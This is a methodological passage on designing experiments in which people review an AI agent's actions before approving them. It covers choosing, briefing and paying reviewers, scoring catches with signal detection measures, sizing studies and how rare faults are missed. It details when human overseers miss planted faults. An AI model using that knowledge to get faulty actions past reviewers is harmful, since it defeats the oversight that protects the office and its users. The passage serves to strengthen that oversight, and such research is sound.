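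The record of evidence should cover what reviewers do outside the display. In the third Magentic-UI study, people could use a web browser freely, and many redid the agent's task themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think this may have made the results for the two displays more similar. Several participants said they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake. Reviewers who redo the task may catch an error whichever display they see, so their catches measure their skill at the task more than the effect of the display. Experimenters can separately report the decisions reviewers made after redoing the task, or give reviewers too little time to redo it.

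## Choosing, briefing and paying the reviewers

A person who redoes an agent's whole task in a laboratory might only glance at the same work in an office. How carefully reviewers check depends on who they are, what the experimenters tell them, what they earn and what the agent did in the first few cases. Changing any of these can raise or lower the catch rate, even if the cases stay the same.

### Matching the reviewers to the errors

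Studies of this kind have used volunteers, crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online), employees and domain experts.

| Reviewers | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | Pilots and rough comparisons of screens | They have nothing at stake, and may be unusually interested in AI |
| Crowd workers | Comparisons that need hundreds of people | They rarely have specialist knowledge, and they earn more per hour by finishing quickly |
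| Employees who already use the agent | Estimating how many faults their office would stop | There are few of them, and they may worry about what their employer will learn |
| Domain experts | Faults that take training to recognise | They are scarce and expensive, so each may judge only a few cases |

Whether crowd workers are good enough depends on the errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people in the United States check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. For each of ten tables, participants read a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI" and marked the figure correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the statements, so they knew which were wrong.

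People caught 82% of the figures with slips such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of the figures that broke the rules for valid values, although the rules appeared on every screen. They also wrongly flagged one correct figure 79% of the time, because recognizing it as correct required knowing two ways to measure emissions from electricity. If most of the test items are like these last two, crowd workers' results will mainly reflect how little they know about the subject.

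Skill at the task seems to matter more than experience with agents. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found that advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults in a coding agent's work and beginners fixed 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. People who often used agents did no better than those who rarely did. In another field, Klein (2007) reports in *Detection and correction of data errors in the practice of actuarial pension consulting* that consulting actuaries are effective at detecting errors in data.

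Reviewers' attitudes to AI also matter. Beck and colleagues asked 1,230 of their participants about AI and automation a week before the task. The sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also flagged more correct figures. Their higher accuracy may depend on the mix of cases. Four of the seven figures that counted towards accuracy were wrong, so flagging everything would have scored 57% and accepting everything 43%. In an office where few actions are faulty, false rejections would lower the sceptics' accuracy more, and their advantage could disappear.

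### Teachers correcting a wrong mark

Reviewers with the right knowledge may still let an error stand. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this on 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise and a list showing which of the five answers were right. The exercise already had a mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. The student deserved 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were right, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was.

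The researchers randomly told each teacher that either a colleague or an AI system had given the mark. The teachers then gave their own marks, and the researchers measured how far each was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off.

| Average distance from the fair mark | "Colleague" | "AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Original mark too harsh | 1.39 points | 1.59 points |
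| Original mark too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimate that harsh marks stayed 0.30 points further from the fair mark under the AI label than under the human label. This made the gap 22% larger, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8% to 36%. Without the adjustment, the difference is only 0.20 points, or 14%. Both percentages measure how far the marks remained from the fair mark, not how many teachers corrected them.

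The label made no reliable difference when marks were lenient. The interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, but in a combined analysis the label mattered more when marks were harsh.

Megalokonomou suggests in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026) that people take strictness as a sign of competence. The evidence for this is hard to reconcile, because teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions, yet the paper attributes most of the effect on harsh marks to teachers seeing the AI as more competent. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so some may have been justifying their choice.

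The AI label had a clear effect on harsh marks among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. It had little or no effect among the others. Goulas and colleagues advise caution because some intervals overlap. Still, an office shouldn't assume that its most enthusiastic AI users will make the best reviewers.

Teachers could easily work out the fair mark from the list of right and wrong answers, so the experiment tested their willingness to overrule a mark more than their ability to spot an error. Because every mark was wrong, the experiment also couldn't show how often teachers would have changed a correct one.

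Experts don't always defer to AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. Researchers who want to know whether their own experts give AI too much or too little weight could borrow a design from *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026). In that study, 372 Danish doctors decided on urinary tract infection cases before and after seeing a diagnostic signal, presented either as an AI prediction or as an equally accurate dipstick test.

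The teachers' results are also a reason to plant errors in both directions. An agent that handles expense claims might refuse a valid claim or pay an invalid one, and reviewers may be more willing to overrule one of these errors than the other.

### Finding errors or finishing the job

If experimenters tell reviewers to find the errors, the catch rate measures how well they can spot errors when they try. If experimenters instead tell them to finish a job with the agent's help, the reviewers must also decide whether to check its work, so someone who misses an error may have checked and overlooked it or may never have checked.

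In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, thirty-six people used a coding agent on six short programming tasks. They had to get the code through a set of automatic checks and hand it over when they were satisfied. On two tasks the agent's code was correct, on two it had a fault that made the checks fail, and on two it had a silent fault that they missed. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions, and participants decided for themselves how much further to look.

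In one task, the agent's program added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund did, because the balance should then have been zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They had usually checked something:

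| | First round (36 silent faults) | Second round (35 silent faults) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked anything beyond the required tests | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's risks | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence of the fault | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the fault | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the fault | 10 | 18 |

(The last row includes two faults that people fixed by another route.)

After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. One said the results made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly. In the second round, people checked about as often as before but chose better checks, and the share of silent faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. The feedback may have led them to treat a programming job as a search for errors. But they had also had more practice by then, and every participant got the feedback, so the study can't separate the effect of feedback from that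 of practice.

Even the first-round figure may be higher than it would be in ordinary work. Participants wore glasses that recorded their gaze and a watch that recorded their heart rate, so they were unlikely to forget that they were being observed.

Experimenters can measure the effect of the instructions by giving all reviewers the same cases but randomly assigning them one of two briefings. One might read, "Some of these requests contain mistakes. Reject any that do." The other might read, "Get the supplier accounts finished. The agent will ask for your approval as it works." Suppose the first group catches 80% of the faults and the second 50%, with similar false rejection rates. Then about 20% of the faults are too hard for these reviewers even when they search, and another 30% get through because people with a job to finish don't search as hard. Showing better evidence on the screen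 might help with the 20%, but it would do little about the other 30% if reviewers miss those faults because they don't read the screen.

### Deception, consent and debriefing

The second briefing works only if the experimenters don't reveal that they planted errors. In the consent form, they can truthfully tell participants that they will review an agent's work, that the agent can make mistakes, and that the researchers will explain the full purpose at the end. Experimenters rarely need to lie by saying that the agent is always right or that nobody has altered its work.

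Some experiments depend on a false statement. Beck and colleagues said that an AI had produced figures they had in fact chosen, so that they could control which ones were wrong. A seeded-error experiment can often avoid making a false statement by starting from a real agent's runs and describing them as "based on" the agent's work. Even a vague hint can make people suspicious, though, as it did with some of the *BMJ*'s reviewers.

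Before the debriefing, experimenters should ask participants whether they suspected that the errors were planted. They can then report the catch rate with and without those who did. In the debriefing, they should explain which errors were planted and why they didn't disclose this earlier, and let participants withdraw their data. If the study used a real product's name, they should also tell participants that the product didn't make those errors. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with errors planted in an AI tool's output, in which participants consented beforehand and were debriefed afterwards. Secretly testing employees during their normal work is harder to justify because they haven't agreed to take part in a study.

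### What early errors do to later decisions

Beck and colleagues randomly varied three things in their experiment:

| What varied | Versions | Effect on the other seven figures |
|---|---|---|
| The first three figures | All correct or all wrong | None that mattered |
| Work after flagging an error | None, or entering the right figure | Fewer flags on wrong and correct figures alike |
| Bonus | None, or £0.75 for the most accurate 10% | None that mattered |

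The researchers expected three wrong figures at the start to make people more suspicious and three correct ones to make them more trusting, but neither happened. One likely reason is that people had to notice the early errors for themselves, so someone who accepted all three wrong figures would have had no reason to distrust the AI.

Participants in the experiment by Anthis and colleagues couldn't overlook the errors. They watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams, guessed each time whether it would succeed, and later saw a summary of the results. The tool failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams.

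The 577 participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. The bid determined whether people bought but not what they paid, so their best strategy was to bid exactly what the chance was worth to them.

The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. People who didn't mind risk and expected the tool to keep failing at the same rate would have bid about 45, 35 and 25 cents. Between one error and five, actual bids fell by 6 cents, whereas the bids of such people would have fallen by about 20. The comparison is rough because participants had to write the tool's instructions and may have doubted their ability to write them. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25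 cents after errors on hard ones, but the difference wasn't reliable.

These bids measure how much people wanted to use the tool, not how carefully they would have checked its work. The coding study offers some evidence about checking. Its participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure makes people alert for a short time.

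That may be right, but only six people had a correct task in between. The two counts also add up to 13, while the paper's overall percentage corresponds to 14. People whose silent fault came before the visible failure in the round fixed it 39% of the time. If alertness had merely worn off, we would expect a rate near 39% again, not 9%, so chance probably explains part of the difference.

Practice cases need care for the same reason. If one of two practice cases is faulty and the experimenters say so, reviewers may conclude that half of the remaining cases are faulty too. Klein (2001) argues in *Detecting errors in data* that people's expectations about how common errors are can affect how well they detect them. Experimenters should therefore give all groups the same practice and, unless they are studying feedback, wait until the end to give feedback on the main cases.

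### The cost of saying no

Having to enter the right figure after flagging an error mainly made people less ready to flag figures. They let more wrong figures through, but they also flagged fewer correct ones. Accuracy was 68% with the extra work and 66% without it, and a fuller analysis found no difference.

On many approval screens, approving takes one click but rejecting requires an explanation. An experiment can introduce this imbalance by accident if the researchers ask "What was wrong?" after every rejection to find out whether the reviewer spotted the planted error. To avoid this, they can ask for a reason of similar length after approvals, or save the questions until the reviewer has decided on every case. If the office under study requires a reason for each rejection, the experiment should too.

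### A payment rule that rewards reading

The bonus in *Bias in the Loop* went to the top 10% of participants, so it was worth an average of only 7.5 pence each, on top of a fixed £1.95 for about nine minutes of checking. Beck and colleagues suggest that the prize may have been too low or seemed out of reach, or that people may already have been doing their best.

Their result therefore doesn't show that pay is unimportant. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) notes that money is the main incentive in crowdsourced studies of decisions made with AI, but the evidence on bonuses is mixed. According to *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), bonuses don't uniformly improve performance. Klein found that incentives did affect how actuaries looked for errors.

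A badly designed bonus can do harm. Take the invented reviewer from the start, who judged 40 cases, caught 7 of the 10 faults and approved 24 of the 30 sound cases. The table compares this reviewer's bonus with what two people who read nothing would earn:

| | 50¢ per fault caught | 10¢ per right decision | 30¢ per fault caught, 10¢ per sound case approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | $5.00 | $1.00 | $3.00 |
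| Approve everything | $0.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Read the cases | $3.50 | $3.10 | $4.50 |

If the experimenters pay only for catching faulty actions, reviewers earn the most by rejecting everything. Paying equally for every right decision removes that problem, but a reviewer who reads 40 cases then earns only ten cents more than one who approves them all unread. With the weights in the last column, a reviewer who reads the cases earns $1.50 more than one who approves or rejects everything unread.

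The weights should reflect what errors cost at work. Suppose a missed fault costs the office $60 and a needless rejection costs $20. Dividing both by 200 gives the 30 and 10 cents in the last column. The weights and the share of faulty cases both affect how sure a reviewer should be before rejecting a case.

If reviewers' time is scarce at work, the rule should charge for it on the same scale:

bonus = 30¢ × faults caught + 10¢ × sound cases approved − 0.25¢ × minutes used

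The 0.25 cents corresponds to a reviewer who costs the office $30 an hour, or 50 cents a minute. Reading every case for a minute costs 10 cents in total and still pays well. Spending ten extra minutes on one doubtful case costs 2.5 cents, which is worthwhile only if the extra time is reasonably likely to correct a wrong decision.

A fixed fee for the whole task undermines this rule. Crowd workers who could earn $12 an hour elsewhere lose 20 cents for every extra minute they spend on the task, which is 80 times the intended charge. Experimenters can avoid this by paying for a session of fixed length, so that nobody gains by leaving early.

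Reviewers should know how their pay is calculated before they start but see their earnings only at the end, since a running total would reveal which decisions were right. Offering a bonus for catching faults also reveals that there are faults to catch. A study of whether people check at all should therefore tie the bonus to the outcome of the job. For example, if the agent's job is to send totals to an auditor, reviewers could earn the bonus when the auditor receives the correct totals and nothing else.

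## Scoring the decisions and sizing the study

Catch rates and bonuses both depend on what the experimenters count as a catch. Suppose a reviewer stops the email to the auditor because the name report.csv looks too vague. The raw rows aren't sent, but the reviewer never noticed them. Experimenters need a rule for such cases before they look at the results, or they may choose whichever rule favours the screen they hoped would do better.

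### What counts as a catch

One solution is to score each faulty case twice, once for whether the reviewer stopped the action and once for whether the reviewer found the planted error:

| Response to a faulty case | Stopped the action | Found the error |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects and names the planted error | Yes | Yes |
| Rejects and names something else | Yes | No |
| Rejects because "the numbers look off" | Yes | Only if the reason points to the wrong number |
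| Rejects and names the error but can't correct it | Yes | Yes, with the repair scored separately |
| Approves but mentions the error | No | Yes |

The main catch rate should be based on the reviewer's decision to approve or reject, because the same rule then works for sound cases. Sound cases contain no planted error, so scoring by "found the error" gives no matching false rejection rate.

The two scores may not differ much. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers with the conventional prompt rejected 54 of 120 faulty requests and 10 of 120 sound ones. If people who overlook a fault reject as often as they reject sound requests, only about six of the 54 rejections were for the wrong reason.

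To score written reasons, experimenters need a key that describes each planted error and gives examples of matching and non-matching answers. Two raters who don't know which screen the reviewer saw can then apply the key independently. Having reviewers mark the evidence is simpler. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. People who saw the theme also had to pick out the words that belonged to it. Similarly, a reviewer who rejects a request could click on the step or file that contains the problem.

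"Not sure" answers are harder to score. Suppose a reviewer rejects six of ten faulty cases, approves two and is unsure about two. The catch rate is 75% if the experimenters leave out the unsure answers, 60% if they count them as misses and 80% if they count them as catches. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones, left such answers out of its main measure. This is common, but it inflates the scores of cautious people, who answer "not sure" on the hardest cases.

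*A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* (Robson, Searston and colleagues, 2024) describes a handwriting study with this problem. Professional examiners were right 73% of the time, wrong 4% of the time and undecided in the rest. Novices were right 80% of the time and wrong 12%. Which group did better depends on how you count the undecided answers. Robson and colleagues recommend asking two questions instead. In an approval study, everyone would have to approve or reject, and then say whether they had enough evidence to decide. If the office's real screen has an "ask a colleague" button, the experiment should include it and report separately how often people use it.

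### Separating skill from readiness to reject

Signal detection theory measures reviewers' skill separately from their readiness to reject. It assumes that each case gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of a fault. Faulty cases usually give more than sound ones, but the amounts overlap because a sound case can look odd and a faulty one can look ordinary. The reviewer rejects a case when the evidence passes a threshold. The simplest version assumes that the evidence is normally distributed for each type of case, with the same spread for both.

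Let *H* be the catch rate and *F* the false rejection rate. The function *z*, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. For example, *z*(0.50) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. Most spreadsheets can calculate it. Then

d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance, in standard deviations, between the averages of the two distributions. It is 0 for someone who can't tell faulty cases from sound ones. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages. When *c* is 0, the share of faulty cases the reviewer approves equals the share of sound cases he or she rejects. A higher *c* means fewer rejections.

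The hypothetical reviewer who caught 7 of 10 faults and rejected 6 of 30 sound cases has a *z*(*H*) of 0.52 and a *z*(*F*) of −0.84, which give a d′ of about 1.37 and a *c* of about 0.16. Someone who rejected 70% of all cases at random would have the same catch rate but a d′ of 0 and a *c* of −0.52.

The difference can be just as large with real people. Robson and colleagues had 44 fingerprint experts and 44 novices judge whether pairs of prints came from the same finger. The experts and novices recognised similar shares of the matching pairs, 77% and 70%, but the experts wrongly declared a match for only 12% of the non-matching pairs, compared with 52% for the novices. These rates give a d′ of about 1.9 for the experts and 0.5 for the novices.

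Papers differ in which answer they treat as positive. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a negative *c* means a tendency to accept an AI's advice, but in the formulas above it means a tendency to reject the agent's action. Comparing values of *c* between studies therefore requires checking which answer each study treats as positive.

### The four approval screens

Hossain and colleagues don't report d′ or *c*, but their published counts are enough to calculate both. The values below pool the decisions of all 20 people in each group, as if a single reviewer had made them:

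| | Catch rate | False rejection rate | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Detailed prompt | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Chronological log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Consequence view | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

As the screens showed more, reviewers got better at telling faulty requests from sound ones and also became more willing to reject requests. If people using the consequence view had rejected only 8.3% of sound requests, as people with the conventional prompt did, then with a d′ of 1.77 they would have caught about 65% of the faults. So of the 31-point rise in the catch rate, about 20 points came from better discrimination and 11 from greater willingness to reject.

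These estimates are rough. Even if every decision were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the rise in d′ from the plainest screen to the richest would run from about zero to 1.1. The interval is wide partly because each group's false rejection rate is based on only 10 to 17 rejections. Experimenters who want to estimate d′ precisely therefore need many sound cases as well as faulty ones.

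Accuracy alone can hide a change in the criterion. Benk and Miller gave some people solving word puzzles a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time. These people were about as accurate as those without AI help, and their d′ didn't differ reliably. But their *c* was 0.19 lower with a plain recommendation and 0.34 lower with an added explanation, which in this study means they needed less evidence to say that the theme was there. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their criterion was no different. Benk and Miller call the shift in *c* a "hidden bias". Whether it does harm depends on which kind of mistake is worse.

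### When d′ misleads

A reviewer who catches every fault has a catch rate of 1, and *z*(1) is infinite. Perfect catch rates are common when each person sees only six faulty cases. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of cases. *Evaluation of a Frequency-Lowering Algorithm for Adults With High-Frequency Hearing Loss* does this, changing 24 correct detections out of 24 to 24.5 out of 25. Robson and colleagues instead replace a rate of 1 with (*n* − 0.5)/*n* and a rate of 0 with 0.5/*n*, where *n* is the number of cases of that type.

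Either correction makes the score depend on the length of the test. Under the first, a perfect reviewer gets a d′ of 2.9 after six faulty and six sound cases but 4.1 after 24 of each. Experimenters shouldn't compare individual scores from tests of different lengths, and they should choose the correction in advance.

The assumption of equal spread is also doubtful here. Some planted errors are obvious and others are well hidden, so the evidence probably varies more among faulty cases than among sound ones. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which half the items are easy, with a true d′ of 3, and half are hard, with a true d′ of 1. Treating them as one kind gives an average distance of 1.88 instead of 2, and a spread 1.32 times as wide as that of the other distribution.

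When the spreads differ in this way, d′ comes out too high for reviewers with a strict criterion and too low for lenient ones. An alternative measure, *d*ₐ, allows for this:

*d*ₐ = √2 × (distance between the averages) / √(σ²_faulty + σ²_sound)

Here σ is the standard deviation of each distribution, and *d*ₐ equals d′ when the two standard deviations are equal. With the spreads from the example by Trippas and colleagues, the gap between the conventional prompt and the consequence view would be 0.67 in *d*ₐ, compared with 0.52 in d′, so d′ may understate how much the consequence view helped.

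Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da* (Levi, Danino and colleagues, 2026) argues that memory researchers should abandon d′, partly because a difference in bias can look like a difference in ability when measured with d′. Trippas and colleagues reanalysed 22 studies of logical reasoning with 993 participants. They found no systematic difference in spread once they allowed for differences between people and between items, and concluded that yes-or-no answers are enough in that field.

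For approval decisions, it seems sensible to check the spreads of the distributions for sound and faulty cases. Experimenters can estimate these by combining each decision and its confidence rating into one scale, from "certain it is sound" to "certain it is faulty". They can also use the scale to calculate the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a randomly chosen faulty case gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen sound one, counting ties as half. The area is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination, and calculating it doesn't require assuming a particular shape for the distributions.

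Pooling people's results also distorts d′. Trippas and colleagues imagine two people who each have a d′ of 1. One rejects less often, with a catch rate of 31% and a false rejection rate of 7%, and the other rejects more often, with rates of 84% and 50%. Their pooled rates of 57% and 28% give a d′ of only 0.76. For this reason, the values for the four screens probably understate the typical reviewer's d′. Pooling could even make two equally good screens appear different if people's readiness to reject varied more with one screen than with the other.

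### Decisions that belong together

Someone who approves the first request without reading it will probably approve the next one too, so six decisions by one person contain less information than six decisions by different people. Decisions about the same case also resemble each other, because some errors are easier for everyone to catch.

Ignoring differences in difficulty between cases makes results look more certain than they are. Robson and colleagues simulated a training course that had no effect, with a 24-case test before it and a different one afterwards. When three of the cases in the later test were very easy, the simulated novices' scores rose by a statistically significant amount in more than half of the simulations.

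A mixed-effects model allows for both kinds of similarity. For a comparison of the log with the consequence view, it could have this form:

probability of rejection = Φ(β₀ + β₁ × faulty + β₂ × view + β₃ × faulty × view + person + case)

The function Φ, the inverse of *z*, converts a number of standard deviations back into a proportion. If "faulty" is ½ for faulty cases and −½ for sound ones, and "view" is 1 for the consequence view and 0 for the log, then with the log, d′ is β₁ and *c* is −β₀. The consequence view changes d′ by β₃ and *c* by −β₂.

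The "person" term is how much more readily this reviewer rejects than the average reviewer, and the "case" term is how much more often reviewers reject this case than the average case. Statisticians call these random intercepts. The model treats the people and cases as samples from larger groups. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* explains this approach for research on reasoning, where the aim is to learn about arguments in general, not only the ones tested. Experimenters can also add random slopes, which let the effect of a fault or a screen vary between people or cases.

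With only six faulty cases, an estimate of one person's d′ is very uncertain. The model moves such estimates towards the group average, more strongly when there is less data. *Assessing cognitive dysfunction in Parkinson's disease* used a similar model because its online test had many participants but few trials for each.

Hossain and colleagues fitted a similar model with random intercepts for people and scenarios, adjusting for task type, workflow length and case order. But a model can't make up for a lack of variety in the cases. If a thousand reviewers judge the same six faulty requests, the experimenters will know very precisely how the screens compare on those six and much less about how they compare on others.

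### How many reviewers are enough

Suppose experimenters want to repeat the comparison between the log and the consequence view, and expect the same unsafe approval rates of 32.5% and 24.2%. They accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of finding this one if it exists, which researchers call 80% power. The usual formula for the number of decisions in each group is

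*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% and the 0.84 to the 80%. With the unrounded rates, *n* is about 455 faulty decisions per screen.

That would be enough if the decisions were independent, but one person's decisions are correlated, so the experimenters multiply the number by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of faulty cases per person and ρ is the correlation. If ρ is 0.2 and everyone judges six faulty cases, the design effect is 2. The study then needs about 910 decisions on faulty cases per screen, or about 150 people, compared with the 20 whom Hossain and colleagues had.

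The value of 0.2 is an assumption, and the answer depends on it. The table gives the number of people needed for each screen:

| Faulty cases per person | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 76 | 114 | 152 |
| 12 | 38 | 80 | 122 |
| 24 | 19 | 63 | 107 |

The correlation may have been lower than 0.2 in the original study, because the published interval is only slightly wider than it would be for independent decisions. But even with no correlation, the study would need almost four times as many people. A pilot with a few dozen reviewers would give a rough estimate of ρ.

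Giving each person more cases only modestly reduces the number of people needed. If ρ is 0.2, doubling the faulty cases per person from 6 to 12 saves 30 people per screen, and the study still needs at least 91 per screen however many cases each person reviews. The longer session may also tire the reviewers.

Having everyone use both screens reduces the number of people needed far more. Each person's general readiness to reject then affects both screens equally and cancels out when they are compared. With three faulty cases on each screen and a ρ of 0.2, about 120 people would be enough for the whole experiment, compared with about 300 in two separate groups. The calculation assumes that the screens affect everyone about equally. Experimenters also have to alternate which screen comes first, because what people learn from one may change how they use the other.

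### Writing the plan down first

Robson and colleagues recommend that researchers fix their choices before they see the data and publish them, which is called preregistration. Hossain and colleagues didn't preregister their analysis. For the repeat study, the plan might include these rules:

1. Use the reviewer's final decision on each case as the main outcome.
2. If the reviewer runs out of time, record whatever the office's software would do by default.
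3. If someone finds a real error in a supposedly sound case, drop that pair for every reviewer.
4. Exclude people only for reasons unrelated to their accuracy, such as a technical failure, and report how many left each group.
5. Compare unsafe approvals with the log and the consequence view first, and label all other comparisons as exploratory.
6. Stop recruiting at 152 people per screen, whatever the results look like by then.

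The plan should also state the smallest difference that would matter in practice. An office might decide that a new screen is worth installing if it prevents at least five unsafe approvals per 100 faulty requests. If researchers choose this number after seeing the results, they can easily call any difference important or treat the lack of a difference as reassuring.

### Reading a result of "no difference"

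With 20 people per screen, a study would detect a true difference of 8.3 points as statistically significant only about 30% of the time if the decisions were independent, and about 17% of the time if ρ were 0.2. A significant result would probably exaggerate the difference, because the observed difference has to be at least 11 points to count as significant.

The confidence or credible interval is more informative than "not significant". The interval for the consequence view includes a benefit of almost 20 points, so an office that cares about differences of five points can't conclude that the view is useless. If a larger study gave an interval from −2 to +2 points, the office could reasonably conclude that the view makes too little difference to matter.

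Larger studies can have the same problem. Some of Benk and Miller's participants explored the evidence with the AI's help but got no recommendation. Their criterion was 0.09 lower than that of people without AI, which wasn't a reliable difference. Benk and Miller conclude that this design keeps people's thresholds about where they would be without AI. But the standard error was 0.06, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.21 to 0.03. That includes the 0.19 drop they found with a plain recommendation, so the two designs may have had the same effect.

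Ruling out a meaningful rise in rejections of sound requests can take more people than detecting a drop in unsafe approvals. Suppose reviewers reject 13% of sound requests with either screen, and the experimenters want the upper end of a 95% interval for the difference to fall below five points. For 80% power, they need about 710 independent decisions on sound requests per screen. If each person judges six sound requests and ρ is 0.2, they need about 240 people per screen, well above the 152 needed to detect the reduction in unsafe approvals.

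## How the share of faulty actions changes what reviewers catch

In most experiments on AI agents, faults are far more common than they are likely to be at work. The prevalence, or share of cases that were faulty, was about 25% in the study of teaching videos, 39% in Yan's simulated day, 50% in Hossain and colleagues' comparison of four approval screens, and 67% in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' comparison of a flowchart, citations and a checklist. A reliable agent at work might take one faulty action in a hundred, or fewer.

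People miss things more often when those things are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. So a reviewer who stops 76% of faulty requests when they make up half of the cases would probably stop a smaller share when they make up a hundredth.

### Tools, tumours and blood cells

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for a tool in cluttered pictures, somewhat like airport X-ray images, with no time limit. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

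The effect also seems to occur among experts at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a hospital. They spread these over nine months so that only about 1% of all the mammograms the radiologists read in that time showed cancer. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory in about three hours.

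| | Cancers missed | Healthy cases flagged | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, about 1% prevalence | 30% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Laboratory, 50% prevalence | 12% | 27% | 1.79 | −0.28 |

(The values of d′ and *c* follow from the published rates and the formulas given earlier.)

The radiologists in the clinic missed 15 of the 50 cancers. All six readers in the laboratory found the same seven of those 15, so those seven weren't hard to see. The higher *c* means radiologists flagged cases less readily in the clinic. Their d′ was also lower there, but the clinic figures come from only 100 readings, so that difference could be due to chance.

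The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result because radiologists should care more about apparently real patients than about a test. But people may concentrate harder when they know someone is checking their answers. The researchers couldn't remove this problem by testing both prevalences in one setting, because radiologists would have noticed a rise to even 10% in the clinic, and a laboratory session at 1% would have required thousands of healthy mammograms.

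A laboratory study avoids the difference in setting. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed data from 2021 in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. The students practised with feedback and then worked without it. Before each block of images, the researchers told them what share would be cancerous. In one experiment, 39 students classified blocks in which 25%, 50% or 75% of the images were cancerous. In the other, 57 students started at 50% and then moved to either 10% or 90%.

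As cancerous cells became rarer, students missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. At 10% prevalence, they missed 51.1%.

Epping and colleagues then tested a common remedy, which is to ask several people and go with the majority. They drew seven students' answers for each image at random and counted the votes. This reduced errors in most conditions, but at 10% prevalence the majority missed even more cancerous cells than the average student did. If each person independently catches a fault with probability *x*, a majority of three catches it with probability

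*x*³ + 3*x*²(1 − *x*)

A majority of reviewers catches a larger share of faults than each reviewer does alone if each catches more than 50%, and a smaller share if each catches less. If three reviewers each catch 76% of faults, a majority of them would catch about 85%. If each catches only 48.9%, as the students did, a majority of three would catch 48.4% and a majority of seven about 47.6%.

An office that uses several reviewers for rare faults should let any one of them stop an action. Three reviewers who each miss 51.1% of faults would all miss the same fault only 13% of the time if their errors were independent. The real figure would probably be higher, because all of them are more likely to approve when faults are rare. The office would also stop more sound actions. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of sound actions, up to 30% would be stopped.

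### From pictures to approvals

No published experiment appears to have varied how often an agent's actions were faulty while people approved or rejected them. The closest evidence comes from studies of people looking at pictures or watching screens.

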